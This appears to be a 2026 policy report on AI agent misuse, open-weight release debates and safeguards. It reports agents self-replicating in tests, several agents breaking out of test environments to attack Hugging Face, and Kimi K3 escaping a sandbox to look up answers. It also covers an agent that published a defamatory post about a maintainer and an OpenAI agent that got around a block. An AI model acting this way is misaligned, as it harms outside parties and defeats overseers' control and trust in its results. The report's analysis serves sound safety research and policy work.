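In the clearest harassment case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for doxxing (publishing people's private details so that others can find or threaten them). It combined tens of millions of records from older data leaks with newly stolen ones, including national health identifiers. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

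One person built the entire platform with a hosted model, and the campaign ran for a month using stolen access keys. Anthropic disrupted the activity, but banning an account doesn't delete data already online.

A hosted model can also help someone build a system that later runs without it. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the subscriber. The agency used the platform, but the engineering Anthropic describes came from a single account.

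A large number of attempts doesn't guarantee a large effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and had more than 250 fake accounts comment on them. Most of the articles attracted hardly any real readers, so the success rate in the formula was close to zero. However, Anthropic stopped the operation early, and the agency might have found readers later.

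### What simulated attacks can show

AISI's simulated attacks, or cyber ranges, measure what a model could do. In the 32-step attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. Such results help estimate the success rate in the marginal-risk formula, but not the number of attempts or the damage, because the test uses a simulated network and has no victims.

The range results may underestimate what a person and a model can do together. When an agent stalls on a real network, a skilled operator can take over for one step and then hand the work back, as Vapor Panda's operator could. The results may also overestimate what the two can do, because a real company may have staff who notice the intrusion and shut it down.

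Capability has been a poor guide to which open-weight models attackers choose. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in cyber tests by AISI and CAISI, and it broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, according to Ding and Anderson. But TeamT5's researchers had not recorded any attacks that used it when they spoke to reporters, and they believe it costs too much for hackers to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly in AISI's long simulations, yet attackers keep using DeepSeek's models.

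### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help inexperienced people do laboratory work of a kind needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

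The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

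Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the task. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI raising it about 2.6-fold.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have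 made no difference or slightly lowered the chance of success.

The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Participants' experience may explain why models that scored well on benchmarks didn't improve laboratory work. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that beginners would struggle to recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

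These results apply to models from mid-2025, mainly the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the study. Models have improved considerably since, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific tools that reduce errors in sequence analysis, one of the main problems in the study. Participants also had only four hours of training and used the models as advisers. Better agents and more experienced users could both increase the benefit. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

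In other respects the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Completing the separate tasks doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project.

The trial therefore can't settle how much current models add to the risk of a biological attack. One successful attack could do so much damage that even a small rise in a tiny success rate would matter, whereas the same rise for a common kind of fraud might be hard to notice. The trial also didn't measure how much an agent would help a trained biologist, who could recognise the wrong sequences that misled the students.

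## Agents without an accountable operator, and the effects of large numbers

The criminals and spies who misuse agents watch what their agents do, but some operators have stopped checking and don't know that anything is wrong, even if they are easy to find. Other operators can't be identified. They can still stop their agents, but the victims don't know whom to ask. Researchers are now testing whether an agent could keep itself running with no operator at all, which would leave victims with nobody to complain to.

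### Operators nobody can identify

The best-known case began in February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to The Shamblog, the blog of Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers. The proposal was a response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

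The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and argued that he was a hypocrite. It was still active on GitHub afterwards, and nobody had claimed responsibility for it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh could reply to the post but had no way to reach the person who could switch the agent off.

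The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between several AI models and ran the agent on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The isolation probably protected the operator's own files, but it did not protect Shambaugh. If the models came from different companies, no provider had a full record of what the agent did.

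Outsiders can't check how much of this the operator steered. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent. If a person suggested the post, the harm to Shambaugh is the same, but the case is weaker evidence about what agents do unprompted.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotes that an AI had made up, and then withdrew the article. Unlike the agent's post, the article had a publisher that readers could identify and that had a reputation to protect.

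GitHub can suspend an account like this one, and a company that hosts the model or rents out the machine may know who is paying. An operator who runs a downloaded model at home does not need some of these companies. Systems that link agents to registered people would help, but only where websites require them.

### Operators who have stopped paying attention

An agent can keep running after its user loses interest. If someone sets up an agent to look for customers every half hour and then forgets about it, it will run 17,520 times over the following year. With a hosted model, the bill may remind the user of the agent, and the agent will stop if the provider closes the account. With a downloaded model on a computer that is always on, the only running cost is electricity.

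A forgotten agent also becomes more dangerous over time. It still holds its user's passwords and reads text from strangers, but nobody installs security updates or checks the logs. Some of the 42,000 exposed OpenClaw installations mentioned earlier may have been forgotten in this way, though there is no public count of how many.

Companies with security staff also miss incidents. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had affected outside parties during cyber evaluations. The search missed some relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had the records, the staff and a strong reason to look, yet one incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A household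 is much less likely to find a similar one.

Outsiders may also discover an incident before the operator discloses it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*, which relies on Reuters, describes nearly 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Researchers found the edits in late August and attributed them to OpenAI's agents, which had apparently used the site as a noticeboard since May. According to Reuters, OpenAI administrators had known of the incident for weeks, but the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI said it couldn't respond to findings it had not been allowed to review.

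### What an agent would need to run without an operator

An agent that sustained itself would need:

- computing power for its model, on machines that it rents or takes over
- money, unless it uses other people's machines
- access, which can mean passing an identity check to open an account or getting into somebody else's system
- a way to persist, by restarting after a failure and making new copies faster than people remove the old ones

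Such an agent would also need its own model weights. An agent that uses a hosted model can copy its harness and memory to another machine, but every copy still depends on the provider. The risk therefore comes mainly from open-weight models and stolen weights. Model size also matters, because far fewer machines could run Kimi K3 than could run a small model.

A person could also start such an agent deliberately and then lose the ability to stop it. The law might still hold that person responsible, but finding them wouldn't end the harm.

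AISI has separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself, with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a bank's checks on new customers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of AISI's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

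As with other long tasks, an agent can do well on each part and still be unlikely to complete the whole. With a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's tasks were also simplified, and many used simulated services. AISI uses the tests mainly to rule out the danger, because a model that fails the components probably can't replicate, while one that passes them all may still fail in practice.

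Palisade Research, a security research group, later tested the whole sequence by having agents break into other computers and run copies of a model there. The success rate of the leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In one run, an agent using an open-weight Qwen model left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead.

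Palisade's researchers told the agents which computers to attack, and those computers had weak defences. Palisade's simulation started with one copy and reached 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. It assumes an unlimited supply of equally easy targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

Whether an agent would spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Suppose 100 copies exist and each makes 0.9 new ones on average. Each generation will be smaller than the last, and the total will reach about 1,000 copies before they die out. If each makes 1.1 instead, the twentieth generation alone will have about 670 copies. An 81% success rate against chosen targets doesn't show whether a real agent's average would be above or below 1. Better security can lower that average even if it doesn't stop every break-in.

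In October 2026 Anthropic published its own tests of AI self-replication involving cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test with some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

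Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that fifteen of the TV boxes could together run a relatively large model, though slowly. Insecure devices are plentiful. In 2025 Cybernews reported on Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's paper. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits if people fear open-weight ones. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University took the risk more seriously. She thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said its likelihood was unknown, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

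There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an agent sustaining itself outside a test. The experiments make such a case much more plausible than it was in 2025, but none shows an agent finding its own targets, getting past normal defences and surviving attempts to remove it.

### Test incidents in the summer of 2026

Several agents caused trouble outside their tests in 2026, though all of them had a known operator. The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and gained control of several of its servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the incident showed that agents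 can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

AISI found a smaller incident in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

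Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, on five other models, had none. These rates are unreliable because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

Kimi K3's escape was milder. During a cyber test, it reached the internet and looked for the answers instead of solving the problems, but it did not attack anyone. The American company Frontier Security ran the test with free AISI software, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. AISI was not involved, although Ding and Anderson describe K3 as breaking out of an AISI environment. Frontier Security said the software's sandbox had a leak. AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring the software and that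 Frontier had caused the problem itself, according to Ticong's (2026) *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

The incident is evidence that a model anyone can download will sometimes go around a restriction to get a better score. It only weakly supports the conclusion of Frontier's chief executive that K3 lacks the guardrails of other models, because American models in other tests went further and attacked outside organisations.

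### What these tests say about consumer products

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the models' cyber classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, but a poor way to estimate how often a customer's agent will misbehave. Comparisons between models call for the same caution. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, says the closed American models it compared with Kimi K3 had their safeguards disabled, while the public versions have them on.

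The tasks were also unusual. A security adviser quoted by TechCentral.ie blamed the OpenAI incident on roughly 200 tasks that were impossible to complete. Errors in some of AISI's instructions led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

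An agent that books restaurants has an easier task than the agents in the tests, and Muse has a gatekeeper that checks its internet traffic. For people who use a company's hosted product, the incidents mainly show what could happen if those protections failed. The tests more closely resemble running a downloaded model without safeguards and with full internet access, although downloadable models are still weaker than Mythos 5.

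AISI's security team stopped the testers' runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had started three days earlier. Most people who run an agent at home have no alert system and nobody to respond to an alert.

### Floods of requests

Agents that work exactly as their users want can still cause harm in large numbers. Writing a request used to take effort, which limited how many requests people sent. An agent removes most of that effort, but a person may still have to read every request.

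Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent propose one improvement a week to a popular software project, and a volunteer needs ten minutes to review each proposal. The reviews would take 167 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, even though each user sends only one proposal a week, which may be a good one.

When everyone uses an agent to apply for jobs, applicants can end up no better off. If 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each applies for 10 by hand, the average employer gets 100 applications. If everyone's agent applies for all 100 jobs, each employer gets 1,000, but still only one applicant in ten gets a job. Anyone who stops using an agent while the others continue will probably do worse, so nobody has a reason to stop. Agents might match people with more suitable jobs, but only if employers can still read the applications properly.

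The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says volunteer communities face an "agentic tidal wave" and gives Shambaugh as an example. It doesn't measure how many requests these communities receive, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

People can respond by refusing agents' work. Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's proposal under a policy that requires a human contributor. Such a rule saves reviewers time, but it also excludes useful contributions, and honest beginners may have to prove that they are human. Fees and limits on submissions discourage mass requests, but they also discourage people who have little money or need several attempts.

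### Agents that react to each other

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can occur even when everyone wants compatible things. If thousands of people in a city ask the same product for a good restaurant on Friday evening, their agents may all try to book the same few tables while other good restaurants stay empty. People do this too, but their tastes and sources of information vary more than those of copies of one model.

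Simple rules that seem reasonable to each user can also produce bad results when agents interact. Suppose two sellers each have a copy of a rare book, priced at about $20. One seller's agent always sets its price 25% above the other's, and the other agent always sets its price 1% below the first's. After each has adjusted its price 20 times, the book costs about $1,400. A maximum price would stop the increase, but only if someone thinks to set one.

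AI agents can collude without making an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Real markets have more sellers and customers who can go elsewhere, so the experiment shows that such collusion is possible but doesn't measure how much shoppers now overpay.

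Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, are poor evidence of how agents behave when left alone. 404 Media found a huge amount of "clearly human activity" there, from people pretending to be impressive agents. According to beSpacific's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), Ardi Janjeva, Carolyn Ashurst and Rick Hennessy of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, drew a different lesson from the site, arguing that users had amplified the risks, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident.

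Moltbook also showed that a shared site can connect agents that have nothing else in common. For a time, an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Even owners who had secured their own computers were vulnerable through a service that someone else ran.

### Better and worse bargainers

When agents negotiate with each other, the user with the better agent may get the better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. The results varied considerably with the model used, and some agents spent more than their budget. This could also happen outside an experiment. If Muse did hint that Matt Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, a patient buyer's agent could have found that out and insisted on the lower price.

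Small differences add up for people who use an agent for most of their shopping. If a better agent saved 3% on $10,000 of negotiable spending a year, its user would be $300 better off. When individuals deal with each other, some of that money would come from people who couldn't afford the better agent.

Agents could also make bargaining more equal. Confident people and those who can hire an expert already get better deals. A cheap agent may help a shy tenant more than it helps an experienced landlord, and may help both when they deal with a company that has its own pricing software. If prices keep falling, more people will be able to afford good agents, although those who pay most may always have better ones.

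People may not notice that they have a worse agent. A mistake like Robb's appears in a message he can read, but someone whose agent paid $40 too much for a sofa sees only a completed purchase. They would have to know what price another agent could have got to notice the overpayment.

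## Deciding what to release, and in what form

A developer can change almost anything about an AI agent after launch, except what it has already let people copy. The clearest example is a model's published weights. In the summer of 2026, companies and officials argued publicly about whether to allow developers to publish them. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

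### The case for wide access

Much of the technology industry opposed a ban and replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including the OpenClaw project as well as OpenAI and Google, which keep their own best models private. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought it reasonable to worry about government restrictions after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

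The main benefit of open weights for someone with a personal agent is privacy, because the text of their messages can stay on their own computer instead of going to a model provider. The signatories make a similar argument for businesses, which want to control their data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

Open weights also help people who never run a model themselves. New companies can build products without paying to train a model, and the competition lowers prices. Researchers can look inside a model instead of only sending it questions. For example, the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models but acknowledge that open weights let people adapt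 AI to languages that the big companies serve badly.

The signatories also warn against leaving the technology to a few providers, because each one becomes a single point of failure. The June shutdown supports their warning, since one government directive cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 for about 19 days.

Their argument about defence also had a recent example. After the July attack on Hugging Face, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. None of the passwords and keys mentioned in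 the log left the company.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs open weights, because a provider that had vetted Hugging Face beforehand could have given it a less restricted hosted model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Smaller companies may find that difficult, though one reader of the disclosure said that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers.

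### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting release is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

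The letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they don't think a ban is the right response.

Someone can support restriction without believing that most users are dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many people lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is a highly motivated minority. Removal can be cheap for people who know how. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200.

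Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position within days, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposing a blanket ban. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

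Amodei wants three narrower measures. The United States should keep powerful chips away from China, governments should act against large-scale distillation, and every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests. The first two mainly address the military power of authoritarian governments, and only the testing requirement deals directly with misuse by criminals or small groups. Mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, though critics have accused the company of trying to protect its business.

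The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Amodei doubts that this is enough in biology, where an attacker with a good model might produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

The answer may differ between fields. A commenter replying to the AI safety researcher O'Brien (2026) argued that in cybersecurity, language models are better at finding and fixing a flaw than at building a working attack on it, which favours anyone who seriously defends a system. But the commenter added that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously defending. These probably include many home computers with an agent on them.

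### The call for a recall of agents

Some critics wanted to withdraw agents that were already on sale. On 10 October Gary Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compared them to a car with defective brakes and called on the US government to impose a temporary recall. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, had just read about new incidents at Anthropic. He concluded that the problem was not confined to OpenAI and that nobody could trust the current generation of agents. In an earlier interview with PBS, he had asked only for industry standards that change over time and require companies to monitor their agents and use good sandboxes.

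Readers disagreed about whom to blame. One wanted to hold the companies and their executives accountable for defective products. Another objected to the phrase "the AI can't be trusted" and blamed the people who use agents to break into things. He worried that "the computer did it" would become an excuse for crime.

A recall would remove hosted agents, whose providers control access and keep records of use. It would not reach agents that run on downloaded models, many of which have no such controls or records. It could still prevent a lot of harm, since nearly everyone who uses a consumer agent uses a hosted one, but those users would lose a service that most of them have used without serious trouble.

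The developers made more limited changes, which restrict live web access only in their own training and testing. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* describes an incident in September in which an OpenAI agent in training got around a block and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within about 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the agent by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alarm. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on saved copies of web pages, and Anthropic has ended live internet access in its internal tests. Customers' agents can still browse the live web.

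### Testing before release

A test of an open-weight model has to cover what other people might do to it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the worst case, meaning how much harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of material).

Even a thorough test can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Amodei would like testing to settle whether open models pose an increased risk, but if testers found that a model raised the success rate of some attack from 1% to 1.5%, someone would still have to decide whether that was too much. Preferably, they would set the limit before the result is known, because a developer that has spent heavily on training will be tempted to call almost any result acceptable.

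Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. The Singapore Consensus likewise treats the safety of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries, since the models cross borders and no single developer controls them.

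### Access in stages and for vetted users

In a staged release, a developer first gives a limited group access to the model through its own servers and watches how they use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this so that the developer can notice unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

A small first stage will probably miss rare problems. If one user in 10,000 would misuse a model in some new way, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including none of them. People who intend serious harm may also wait until the weights are released. A staged release is better at revealing common accidents and ordinary misuse.

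Some models never leave the first stage. Anthropic gives its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. This lets some defenders use the capability, but it favours those the company already knows. A volunteer who maintains important software may need such a model as much as a bank does but have more trouble getting it.

Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent body, rather than developers, to decide who gets access. They propose three tiers. Models for learning would have limited capabilities and could have open weights. Models for research and business would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. The most capable systems would be available only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. Each system would be assessed on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and would go in the highest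 tier that any of these indicated.

The rule about autonomy causes a problem for consumer agents. Toh and Jain would put systems offered for autonomous operation in the top tier, and their autonomy scale also moves a system towards that tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on outside accounts. Muse and dots fit this description, so under a strict reading the public would lose access to them. Copied harnesses are even harder to classify. A small model published for students becomes much more autonomous as soon as someone connects it to OpenClaw, and the model's developer cannot control that.

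### Less capable versions and private weights

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one for itself or for trusted customers. Ding and Anderson report that by November 2026 several Chinese developers had started doing something similar with cyber capabilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

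The developers may have acted partly out of concern about harm. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would reach a point where their cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, could do real damage. But the government had just proposed export rules for such models, so it isn't clear how much of the change was voluntary.

It is also unclear how much the reductions achieve. O'Brien, who studies methods of this kind, thought Moonshot's results on its private benchmarks were "pretty weak" support for the headlines about them. Someone replied that Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights and would probably publish something less capable than the version it was demonstrating. People can also still download the original Kimi K3, so at best the reduction keeps the public from getting the cyber skills that K3.1 Pro would have added.

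Training a second model just to make a safer public version is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, tests a way to get several versions from one training run. The researchers added separate modules to a network and trained it so that knowledge of a sensitive subject collected in one module. With that module removed, the model performed much like one that had never seen the sensitive material. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In a test with five different combinations of abilities, it cost a fifth as much as training five separate models on filtered data.

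*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3. During training, the network sends hazardous material to a few chosen experts. The developer removes those experts from the public version and keeps the full model for authorised users.

These methods could make it much cheaper for a developer to publish a useful model without some of the full version's knowledge. However, the largest network that Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. The developer also has to protect the full version from theft, and someone can try to teach the public version what it lacks.

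Keeping all the weights private avoids that last problem. The developer keeps every control it has over a hosted model, but the public loses the privacy, research and independence that open weights provide. Alibaba's decision takes more away from its users than Anthropic's does, because many people had built on earlier Qwen models that they could download and adjust.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

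Most safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that it could answer. The knowledge stays in the weights, so someone with a copy only has to undo the refusal. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public experiment. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed material related to biological threats from the data for some of them. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and had no further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In a gentler version,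 a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared many harmless ones, so the filter removed only about 5%.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless themselves but indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did little better than guessing, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

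The filtered models also resisted later training much better than models protected by other means. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they still did clearly worse than the unfiltered model.

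However, the unfiltered model was not very good either. The researchers stopped training when it answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work in a much more capable model, which may work out missing facts from the rest of its knowledge. Several commenters on the paper raised this concern, and one suspected that a model can't be very clever if it is so easy to keep it ignorant of something.

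A more immediate weakness is that filtered models can use dangerous information if they receive it along with a request. Agents make this worse, because a harness with web search constantly supplies the model with documents. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played this down in a footnote, arguing that a person with a search tool could search directly and would gain little from the model.

O'Brien's co-author Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". But in autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that the paper may have been too optimistic, and that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He had judged the value of AI assistance by the chatbots of summer 2025. Agents now help him a great deal with work he already knows how to do, and he expects that they could help a person with bad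 intentions too.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in several studies, but that one version was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They find it hard to explain why the results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

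Filtering training data is poorly suited to most of the harms from consumer agents. A scam requires little more than the ability to write a polite message, which nobody can filter out of a useful model. Cyber skills are somewhere in between. Network defenders need to know how attacks work, so it may be impossible to remove the knowledge an attacker wants without also removing much of what they need. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive cyber material out of training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

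Later work tries to make the filters more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a few unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Removing only those passages could therefore keep more useful text than removing whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to models that work with proteins instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins but no worse at others.

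### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Filtering works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Other safeguards change how the model handles dangerous subjects and are meant to be hard to reverse. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it complements filtering, because it can stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

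In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by suppressing a subject during the main training. Ordinary training adjusts a network so that it predicts text better. At intervals, they adjusted it in the opposite direction on medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained on filtered data before it matched one trained on everything.

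Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text on the subjects it was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger. The result is promising but very new, and a 1-billion-parameter model is far too small to be much use as an agent. Catching up in medicine may be quite different from learning to carry out an attack.

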